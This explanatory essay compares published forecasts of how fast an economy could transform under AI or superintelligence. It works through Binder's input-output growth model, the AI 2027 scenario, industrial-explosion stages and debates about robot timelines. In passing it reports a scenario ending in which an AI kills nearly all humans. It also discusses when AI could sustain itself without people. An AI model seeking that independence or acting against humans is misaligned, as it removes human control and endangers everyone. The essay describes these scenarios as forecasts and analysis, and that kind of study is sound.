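# How fast an economy could transform if a superintelligence directed its investment

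## What does it mean for an economy to transform, and for AI to direct its investment?

An economic transformation is a change in how much an economy produces, what it produces and how people run it, large enough that someone from before the change would hardly recognise the result. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example, and it took generations. Some economists and AI researchers now ask how long a comparable change would take if AI systems did the work and chose what to build. Published answers range from about one year to many decades. Part of that range comes from real disagreement about machines, building sites and politics. The rest arises because authors count from different starting points and time different things.

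Terms that describe what AI can do are more useful here than the common label "transformative AI". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a Stanford document on the economics of transformative AI, takes its definition from the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky, who defines it as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in a much shorter time. Because this definition already includes speed, it cannot help anyone find out how fast the transition would be.

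### When the clock starts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. This is close to the wording in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has modelled the conversion of the US economy industry by industry. Cost matters because an AI accountant priced at ten times an accountant's salary would change few investment plans. In August 2026, Binder judged that current systems were "not close to AGI", although they had begun to prove open problems in mathematics and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

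Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, including planning and management. Economists often borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe this as millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. This is a lower bar than superintelligence because the systems need only match the brightest people, though their number and speed make up some of the difference.

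An economy reaches full automation when it is possible to build machines that do every task needed for production, including physical tasks. In Binder's model, almost no robots exist on the first day of full automation. Building them takes years.

AGI alone is software, so it can design a power station and negotiate the contracts, but people still have to pour the concrete. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec concludes that when machines take over only some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises and the scarcity of that work holds back growth. Once machines can do the whole task, the bottleneck disappears. Measuring the transformation from AGI rather than from full automation therefore adds the time it takes to get machines that can also do the physical work.

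Binder expects the gap to be short. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job already has the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run a machine, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He adds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the last one. The argument about control is good, but the twentyfold figure is less certain because it assumes the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task takes years to learn, the factor is much smaller for many years.

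Superintelligence could arrive before or after full automation. If it came first, it would have to rely on human builders and existing machines. If it came later, it could direct factories that were already automated. "Five years after superintelligence" and "five years after full automation" may therefore be quite different dates. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) estimates that, with present-day production methods, electricity and other utilities would take roughly four to five years to double after full automation. Binder's estimates don't include superintelligence or new technology, so applying this figure to a superintelligent planner requires further assumptions.

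### What an economy owns and what it adds

How fast an economy can grow from a given starting point depends on what it already has and how much of its output it reinvests.

The capital stock is all the machines, buildings and infrastructure used in production at a given moment. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the American stock at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025. Structures account for $76.7 trillion of that, equipment for $11.3 trillion, and intellectual property such as software and research for $7.7 trillion. Households and nonprofit organisations hold about a third of the total, mostly as housing. The machines that can make other machines are all counted as equipment, but they are only part of that category.

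The investment share is the fraction of a year's output that goes to replacing or adding to this stock. Gross private investment was 17.7% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025 and 18.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). Binder uses 18% and counts about 13 points of it as physical capital. The bureau's 2025 figures add up to about 12 points, with equipment at 5.3% of GDP, housing at 3.9%, and business structures at just under 3%. Nearly all the rest of investment is intellectual property. A one-point difference has little effect on Binder's results. It matters more that a third of the physical investment is housing, because builders can switch to building factories, but finished houses can't produce machine tools.

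Most of this investment replaces existing capital rather than adding to it. In the first quarter of 2026, gross private investment ran at $5.63 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026). After subtracting the capital that wore out or became obsolete, the bureau's *Net domestic investment* (2026) shows $1.25 trillion. About 78 cents of every dollar invested therefore went to offsetting that loss.

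The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. DBnomics' *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail* (2026), an online copy of the official accounts, lists gross private investment in 2025 as $5.46 trillion. If that was 17.7% of GDP, GDP was about $30.9 trillion. Dividing the capital stock of $95.7 trillion by that GDP gives a ratio of 3.1. Without the capital of households and nonprofits, the ratio falls to about 2.

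The investment share and the capital-output ratio together give a first estimate of growth:

growth of the capital stock = investment share ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The United States invests 18% of its output and has a capital stock 3.1 times its annual output, so it adds nearly 6% to its capital each year and loses about 4.5% to depreciation. These figures are rough because the capital stock includes public capital and the investment figure does not. If the same economy reinvested everything it made, it would add 32% to its capital each year, or about 28% after depreciation, and double in a little under three years. To double every year, it would also need less capital per unit of output, with fewer houses and shops, more machinery, and factories that run day and night.

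Nobody reinvests on that scale today because there aren't enough workers. As Binder points out, a country that doubled its factories would have no one to staff the new ones. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce partly because additional machines would stand idle. Full automation removes that limit because the economy can then build machines to do the workers' jobs.

### Doubling times

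The doubling time of a growing quantity is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by its continuous growth rate, which is the rate when growth compounds at every instant. The continuous rate is close to the ordinary yearly percentage when growth is slow, but the two differ a lot when growth is fast.

| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 |
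| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row roughly describes the United States in recent years. Real GDP grew 2.8% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even at that pace, the economy would take over 16 years to double.

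Growth figures are easy to misread in two ways. First, forecasters often quote continuous rates without making that clear. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives a maximum rate of 0.788 a year for an automated economy that runs its equipment almost without pause. That looks like 79% annual growth, but it compounds to 120%, which doubles the economy in ten and a half months. Second, readers may take a doubling time to mean that growth is steady. Binder projects that US electricity generation will double in about four years and double again in another two. Growth averages 19% a year over the first period and 41% over the second, so extrapolating from the early years would underestimate the later ones.

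### More output, a different mix, different institutions

A doubling time has to refer to a specific quantity, and "the economy" is too vague. GDP adds up different goods and services by their prices, so a tonne of steel and a haircut each count for what buyers pay for them. This is sensible when prices change slowly, but it gives odd results when machines make one kind of good very cheap.

In an economy that spends 20% of its money on factory goods and 80% on services, suppose the output of goods doubles, their price halves, and services do not change. Total spending stays the same, but real GDP rises by about 15% if it is measured with price weights that update along the way, as in the American accounts. After ten such doublings, factories produce 1,024 times as many goods, while measured GDP has roughly quadrupled. If people chose to spend a growing share of their money on goods, GDP would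 follow physical output more closely. Much of the disagreement between Binder and mainstream economists is about how much falling prices would hold down measured growth.

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP because, he argues, such growth would upend the prices the conversion needs. He prefers physical output because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. That is a fair choice for questions about armies and housing, but a weaker guide to how well off people feel if most of what they want is nursing, teaching or a flat in a particular city. GDP also has gaps. Coyle and Poquiz, in a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that it already misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

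The mix of industries can change long before total output does. In Binder's transition model, the output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities come last. Machinery and metals can double quickly because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities take longer because power generation is already large and adding to it takes a great deal of capital. The same scenario therefore transforms the economy in under a year or in four, depending on which industry is used as the measure. Binder uses energy as his proxy for the whole economy because everything else needs it, and this makes his headline figure one of the more cautious he could have picked.

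The mix of American investment is already changing mildly. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while home building shrank by 3.3% as data centres crowded it out.

Institutions are the laws, firms, markets and governments through which people make economic decisions, and they can change at a different pace from output or mix. A country could quadruple its electricity supply under the same constitution and company law, or rewrite both without building anything. Hadfield and Koh, as summarized by Agrawal and colleagues, think an economy of AI agents would need new foundations, from contract law to market oversight. Binder raises a deeper concern, that full automation could end governments' need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers and weaken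 the accountability that came with that need. Neither argument includes a timescale.

### Who decides what gets built

In late 2026, AI is mostly something people invest in. Business investment, much of it for AI, grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, according to Rainey, and people approved the spending. Binder compares watching Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. AI could direct investment in at least three ways, which differ mainly in who sets the investment share.

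AI could advise firms that compete in markets. Managers would still sign the contracts, and households and companies would still decide how much to save. Firms that took the AI's advice would choose better projects and grow at the expense of firms that did not. The pace of change would still depend partly on people's decisions. In their chapter of the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect managers to underuse machine "geniuses" at first, because managers designed most workflows so that no one has to solve unusual problems.

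AI could also run firms and investment funds itself. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that trade and negotiate as economic actors in their own right, faster than any human, and that may be able to get around rules written with human psychology in mind. In this case, higher prices would reduce consumption and raise the investment share. Binder expects investors in an automated economy to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive before they become cheap.

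As a state's central planner, AI could set the investment share by decree and choose the mix of industries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI might make such planning more efficient than markets, though this is disputed. Their view goes against the economist Friedrich Hayek's long-accepted argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge.

Binder's calculations also include a planner, but only as a mathematical device for finding the fastest path that existing factories allow. In his baseline, the planner holds consumption at today's level while everything else grows, so investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder says no real economy would hold consumption down for that long. A government at war might come closest. Shareholders and households would probably start spending more much sooner if the choice were theirs.

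## What timescales have been proposed, and what does each one measure?

The best-known scenario with AI as central planner is also one of the fastest, and comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Other authors give estimates of five, 20 or 50 years, but few of them measure the same thing.

### A robot economy in a year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine AI far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China open special economic zones, waive the usual bureaucratic requirements and let the AI plan what to build. Displaced workers follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 they make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year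 if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can buy from the ordinary economy.

AI 2027 guesses that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster than they were converted in the Second World War. For growth after that, it points out that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in under a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the plant probably weighs well under a million tons. But an assembly plant depends on steel mills, chip factories, mines and power stations, which an economy that copies itself also has to double. Binder's calculation includes these suppliers and also gives a doubling time of about a year, so the figure may be right even though the car-factory argument is weak.

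A million robots a month is about the rate at which the United States now builds cars. At Binder's illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would be worth $360 billion a year, a little over 1% of American GDP in 2025. The zones also make other things, so their total output is larger. Even so, the first year mainly changes who plans investment and where it goes. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, people are economically obsolete by late 2029, and the AI kills nearly all of them in 2030.

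In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed with *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but allow AI at the level of top human experts in the meantime. The summary accompanying *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by rationing computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. According to a footnote in the scenario, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, before superintelligence arrives. That is an average of 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

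Other quantities in the same scenario change at different rates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubled yearly would grow fourfold. The payment can grow faster than the economy because governments peg it to computing power. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than either of these rates, since people would still think at their present speed.

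### Thirty per cent a year, and a century in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, gives a growth rate. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would soon solve robotics, make large advances in other sciences within years and set off an industrial explosion, meaning self-reinforcing growth of physical production as automated factories and robots build more of themselves. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes his forecast for the decade ahead as "30%/year and beyond" and gives Amodei's figure as 10 to 15%.

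Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth" because it was ten times the average since 1900. Since the figure began as a convenient threshold, its reappearance in later forecasts is not independent evidence that growth would settle at that rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure technological progress instead. They think it more likely than not that the world would make a century's worth of it in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That may be slower than 30% growth. In their calculations, total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, normally grows by 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5, and achieving the same increase in ten years takes growth of 13% a year. An economy that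 doubled every year would grow far more in that decade, mostly by adding machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect this kind of growth, with industrial output doubling every few years or even months.

Some models project much slower growth. In RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, an economy with AI agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one with AI tools, and by 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large.

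### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the transformation into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, so a single forecast could include several speeds.

AI-directed human labour needs no new robots. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises and coordinates them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

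- Ordinary manual workers reach the level of the best, which roughly doubles output per worker.
- All firms become as well run as the top firms, which triples it.
- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI take up manual work, which doubles the workforce.

The product is twelve, rounded to ten. The forum summary of *The industrial explosion* suggests that physical output could rise tenfold "within a few years".

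Some of this gain is probably counted twice, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Materials are a larger problem. Extra shifts would get more out of existing plants, but ten times the output needs far more steel, power and transport, and better instructions don't add physical capacity. In Binder's model, which also includes robots, electricity generation only quadruples in about six years. The tenfold figure is easier to believe for building crews and assembly lines than for the whole physical economy.

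The stage of autonomous robot factories begins when machines can do all the physical work. A network of factories could then copy itself, though no single robot would. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology would take about a year, though their appendix also gives "a few years". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

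Doublings then speed up as robots get cheaper. One estimate, based on how costs fell in other industries, is that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each and the following three take three months each, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If the first three doublings take three years each, the same growth takes nearly 16 years.

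Nanotechnology, with machines that build at the atomic scale, sets the upper speed limit. Small things are quicker to make, and fruit flies, which have brains and respond to what they sense, can double in number within days. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think doubling times could fall to days or weeks. They also extend the cost trends from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so the trends can't hold over such a range, and the estimate of days or weeks has to rest on the comparison with fruit flies.

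One LessWrong reader called the estimates in *The industrial explosion* "systematically too slow". 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* also draws on biology to argue that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long an economy would take to copy itself. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they don't help estimate how long it would take to design machines that copy themselves as fast and can also make steel.

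### Who says five years?

Several of the proposed timescales are about five years, but they measure different things. Benjamin Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates that an AI worker could transform society in five to 20 years even without superintelligence. On this slower path, revenue from AI pays for more chips, and revenue from robots pays for more robots. Todd contrasts this with a faster path, in which AI improves its own algorithms for three to 12 months before the industrial explosion begins.

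His example of the slower path is a simulation from the research group Epoch AI, which Erdil and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. 80,000 Hours reports that with the default settings, GDP doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. The model includes some costs of expanding quickly. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch added further frictions, including the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, and growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

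The economists Korinek and Suh assume in one scenario that full automation takes five years to arrive. According to Cunningham's summary of their results in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), output then doubles every four years. If automation takes 20 years instead, growth reaches about 18% a year, which is nearly as fast because it doubles output in 4.2 years. Faster automation therefore makes growth accelerate sooner, but not much more strongly.

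Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in early 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Binder's figure of four to five years is the time needed to double electricity and other utilities. None of these authors forecasts that a superintelligent planner would transform a whole economy in five years.

### When could AI manage without people?

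Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense requires AI systems to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots so completely that they could go on multiplying if every human died. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

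Lee expects that once a prototype robot has all the abilities of a human body, it will take another 10 to 20 years before 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots are at work. He reasons from Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that he had written six years earlier seemed about to be everywhere. They worked, and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. Humanoid robots also lack good hands, and a prototype may run for an hour or two and need repair after a few days. Lee also doubts that AI would have all the necessary know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

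Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. AI companies need more chips than manufacturers can make, so they have a strong reason to train AI on the work inside chip factories. A sufficiently general system could also learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. Superintelligence might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

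Lee and Cotra are closer on weaker milestones. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society by directing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, which closely resembles Davidson and Hadshar's AI-directed labour. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because the remaining tasks are scattered across places such as a mine in Chile. Cotra can imagine it taking thousands. The economy could be transformed in either case. A country with ten times today's output that still relied on ten million human repairers would be transformed, even though it would not pass Cotra's test.

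### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Starting point | Quantity measured | Duration | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence in 2028 | Robot economy in special zones | A million robots a month within a year, then doubling about yearly | Scenario, with wartime and factory comparisons |
| AI Futures Project | Expert-level AI under a treaty | World GDP | 200-fold in the 2030s | Scenario with an economic model |
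| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | Superintelligence | Economic growth | 30% a year or more | Essay |
| Davidson and Hadshar, directed labour | AI that can manage manual workers | Physical output | Tenfold in a few years | Productivity gaps between workers and firms |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | Robots that can do all physical work | Number of robots | First doubling in one to a few years | Comparable products, cost trends |
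| Davidson and Hadshar, nanotechnology | Atomic-scale machines | Physical machines | Doubling in days or weeks | Biological comparison |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI matches human research effort | Technology | A century's progress in under ten years | Model of research |
| Todd | Capable AI workers, no superintelligence | Change across society | 5 to 20 years | Review of feedback loops |
| *GATE* | AI does 10% of tasks | GDP | Doubles in 5 years, 30-fold in 15 | Simulation |
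| Korinek and Suh, in Cunningham | Full automation after 5 or 20 years | Output | Doubles about every 4 years | Growth model |
| Binder | Full automation, no new technology | Physical output | Doubles about yearly once converted; electricity takes about 4 years from today | Input-output tables |
| RAND | AI agents instead of AI tools | GDP | 3.6 times larger by 2045 | Simulation |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI that survives without people | Probably within 10 years | Judgement |
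| Lee | 2026 | AI that survives without people | Median 50 years | Judgement from past robots |
| Lee | Working humanlike robot | Robots in use | 10 to 20 years to at least 100 million | Judgement from past robots |

### What is left after matching them

The proposed timescales range from one year to 50, but much of that spread disappears if each is restated as the time output takes to grow tenfold after full automation. That takes a little over three years with yearly doublings, as in *AI 2027* or Binder's converted economy, about nine years at Aschenbrenner's 30% annual growth, and about 14 years at Korinek and Suh's 18%.

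Part of the remaining difference arises because one figure measures physical output and the other measures GDP. In the earlier example, doubling the output of factory goods raised real GDP by only 15%. Factories could therefore double their output every year while GDP grew at close to Korinek and Suh's rate. The two figures are compatible, although the models behind them differ in other ways.

Lee's humanoid robots go from 100,000 to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, which means their number doubles every one to two years. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's rate for the first autonomous factories, so most of Lee's 50 years must come from waiting for a good enough robot and from automating the last few tasks. The largest real disagreement is over how long it will take to get a good enough robot, and no growth model can settle that.

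A smaller disagreement concerns the first years of production. If the zones in *AI 2027* started at a million robots a month and doubled that output every year, they would have built 100 million in about three years. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years. Both estimates start from a working robot and count robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent managers can convert car factories within months, while Lee expects years of work on cost, reliability and repair. Lee and Cotra would both track how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots' hands are. Lee would also track what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them.

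## How fast could an economy grow if machines did all the work?

Dividing American output by American capital suggested that an economy reinvesting everything it made would double in a little under three years. That calculation lumps together houses, shops and machine tools, though only some help to make more capital. To separate them, economists use an input-output table, an official account of what each industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

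The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, as Binder recounts, came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. Only a fully automated economy could sustain this rate, because such an economy would build its own workers.

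### Two industries that need each other

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and materials. In a year, one machine can either build one new machine or produce two tonnes of materials. Each new machine contains two tonnes of materials, and a tenth of all machines wear out every year.

If an economy starts with 100 machines and 50 of them produce materials, those 50 turn out 100 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the other 50 to build 50 new machines. Ten machines wear out a year, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.40 a year and doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.40 = 1.7 years.

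Any other split is slower. With 20 machines building and 80 producing materials, the economy adds 20 machines a year, loses ten, and grows at only 0.10 while 120 tonnes of materials pile up. With 80 building and 20 producing materials, growth is also 0.10, because materials run short and 60 of the building machines stand idle. An economy can therefore grow at the von Neumann rate only with one particular mix of industries, and an economy with a different mix has to convert first.

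If every machine ran for twice as many hours a year, 100 machines would build 100 more and lose ten to wear, so annual growth would rise from 0.40 to 0.90. Growth more than doubles because wear in this example depends on a machine's age, not its use.

By contrast, if each new machine took half a year to install, growth would fall from 0.40 to about 0.33, because the machines entering service today would come from the smaller economy of six months ago. In the economy with doubled hours, the same delay would cut growth by much more, from 0.90 to 0.63.

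### The general equation

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes this form:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output, and dx/dt is how fast each output is rising.
- A is a table of the goods that production uses up. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that goes into one unit of good j.
- B is a table of capital. Each entry is the amount of good i that industry j must own for every unit it produces per year.
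- D is a table of replacements, with the amount of good i that industry j needs each year to make up for wear, per unit of its output.
- c is what households consume, and e is exports.

To find the maximum growth rate, set c and e to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g. Then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and v is the mix of industries. The left side is the output that remains after the economy supplies its factories and replaces worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital it needs to grow at rate g. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees that one growth rate fits a mix in which every industry produces something, and that this is the fastest steady rate. In the machines-and-materials example, g is 0.40 and the mix is two tonnes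 of materials for every machine.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder applies this equation to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. The capital stock in his calculation is about $34 trillion, including $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants. This total excludes houses because no industry needs them to make anything.

The tables are in dollars, but a change in prices alone need not change the growth rate. If the price of materials doubled in the two-industry economy, a machine would contain twice as many dollars' worth of materials, but each dollar's worth would take half as many machines to produce, so the growth rate would still be 0.40.

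Averaging different products within an industry is more worrying. Official capital figures cover only about 70 groups of industries, so a maker of machine tools gets the same figure as every other firm in its group. Dollar values can also mislead when firms book output outside the country where they make it. Ireland appears to have a maximum growth rate of 1.14 a year because multinationals report profits there that its factories didn't earn.

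These problems don't obviously inflate the American result. When Binder uses a coarser table with 45 industries, the American rate falls from 0.61 to 0.54, though part of the drop may be because the capital data come from a different source. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he also distrusts, the rates for the countries he tests range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### From free labour to a working robot economy

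Binder begins with labour that costs nothing, then adds costs and longer running hours. The final row of the table allows for consumption.

| Assumption added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Plants run at wartime hours | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1 year |
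| New capital takes time to enter service | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference because they are cheap compared with the people they replace. In Part 1, a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and does the job of about four full-time employees. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking for about 130 employees. Replacing a worker who cost $70,000 a year therefore takes about $11,000 of equipment.

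The computing figure is much less certain than the price of a robot body. It rests on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computing, growth at wartime hours would be 0.46 instead of 0.79. By Binder's own figures, that would lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to 18, although he later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly. Replying to a reader under his username, djbinder, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag, but he expected costs to fall quickly enough that the drag would not last.

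The figure for wartime hours comes from a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in an emergency, with plants staffed day and night but still stopping for maintenance. Robots might do better because they can change tools and make repairs faster than human crews. If machines wear out in proportion to use, which is plausible for anything with moving parts, growth at wartime hours is about 2.5 percentage points lower.

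Binder assumes that the average wait before production is one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. The result therefore doesn't require every factory to go up as fast as Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days. If the average wait for buildings were two years, growth would still be about 0.48 before the extra cost of mining.

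### Copper, oil and electricity

Mining gets harder as an economy grows because companies dig the best deposits first, but Binder estimates that depletion of metals lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. According to Part 1, producing copper for an economy ten times the present size would take about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. An economy doubling every year would reach that size in a little over three years. Miners would then be close to using ore with only about 0.1% copper. Below that grade, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock and takes 100 to 1,000 times the energy to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would be about 1.3 times larger, and iron is plentiful at any size of economy Binder considers.

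Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and roughly 1,500 billion remain recoverable. About a third of the oil used so far went into building today's capital. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than is left. These are world totals, so a single fast-growing country could grow for longer by buying other countries' oil. When a reader pointed out that factories can turn coal and gas into oil, Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said his estimate applied only to today's production methods.

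Coal supplies would last, but burning coal on this scale would wreck the climate. The alternative is to run everything on electricity, and the headline growth figure looks too high for that. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels is meant to cover the switch to a cleaner grid, and it lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. But when Binder models a fully electric economy directly, growth falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, both at projected 2030 costs. Neither rate includes construction lags. A reader also objected that four hours of storage can't keep a solar grid running, and Binder agreed. The better estimate is therefore that an economy that gives up fossil fuels but keeps today's power plant designs would take closer to two years than one to double, even if it reinvested everything.

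### How much people would consume

Frank Ramsey's model of saving, which economists have used for a century, gives the growth rate a planner would choose when people also care about consumption today:

chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) ÷ η

In this formula, g is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which future benefits lose weight), and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a discount rate of about 10% and an η of about 1.5. With g at 0.59, the formula gives a growth rate of roughly 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years. A 10% discount rate is high for ordinary times, but it makes sense if people fear that war or another catastrophe could deprive them of the future they are saving for.

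Binder's August 2026 article gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. That figure seems to leave out construction lags and higher mining costs, since it implies a maximum rate of about 0.83. Including them raises the doubling time to a little over two years.

One reader of the series asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in such an economy. Much of the output would be machinery that no household buys, and another reader suggested that an arms race could absorb any amount of it. Binder also thinks rivalry would keep saving high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years. The argument works for governments that fear each other but is weaker for shareholders, who may be content to get rich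 more slowly.

A maximum growth rate also can't show whether anyone will try to reach it. Vasco Grilo made this objection when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

### Why 1947 methods would grow faster

All these rates depend on the assumption that robots would produce things as American firms did in 2017, when labour was expensive and capital cheap. In the third instalment of his series, Binder lets production methods change but uses only technology that exists or once existed.

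He finds that the maximum growth rate of the American economy, with free labour, has more than halved since 1947, even though technology has improved enormously. Manufacturers mostly used the improvements to save labour, replacing workers with larger and more expensive machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed for each unit of output. The von Neumann rate depends on capital, not on how many people a factory employs.

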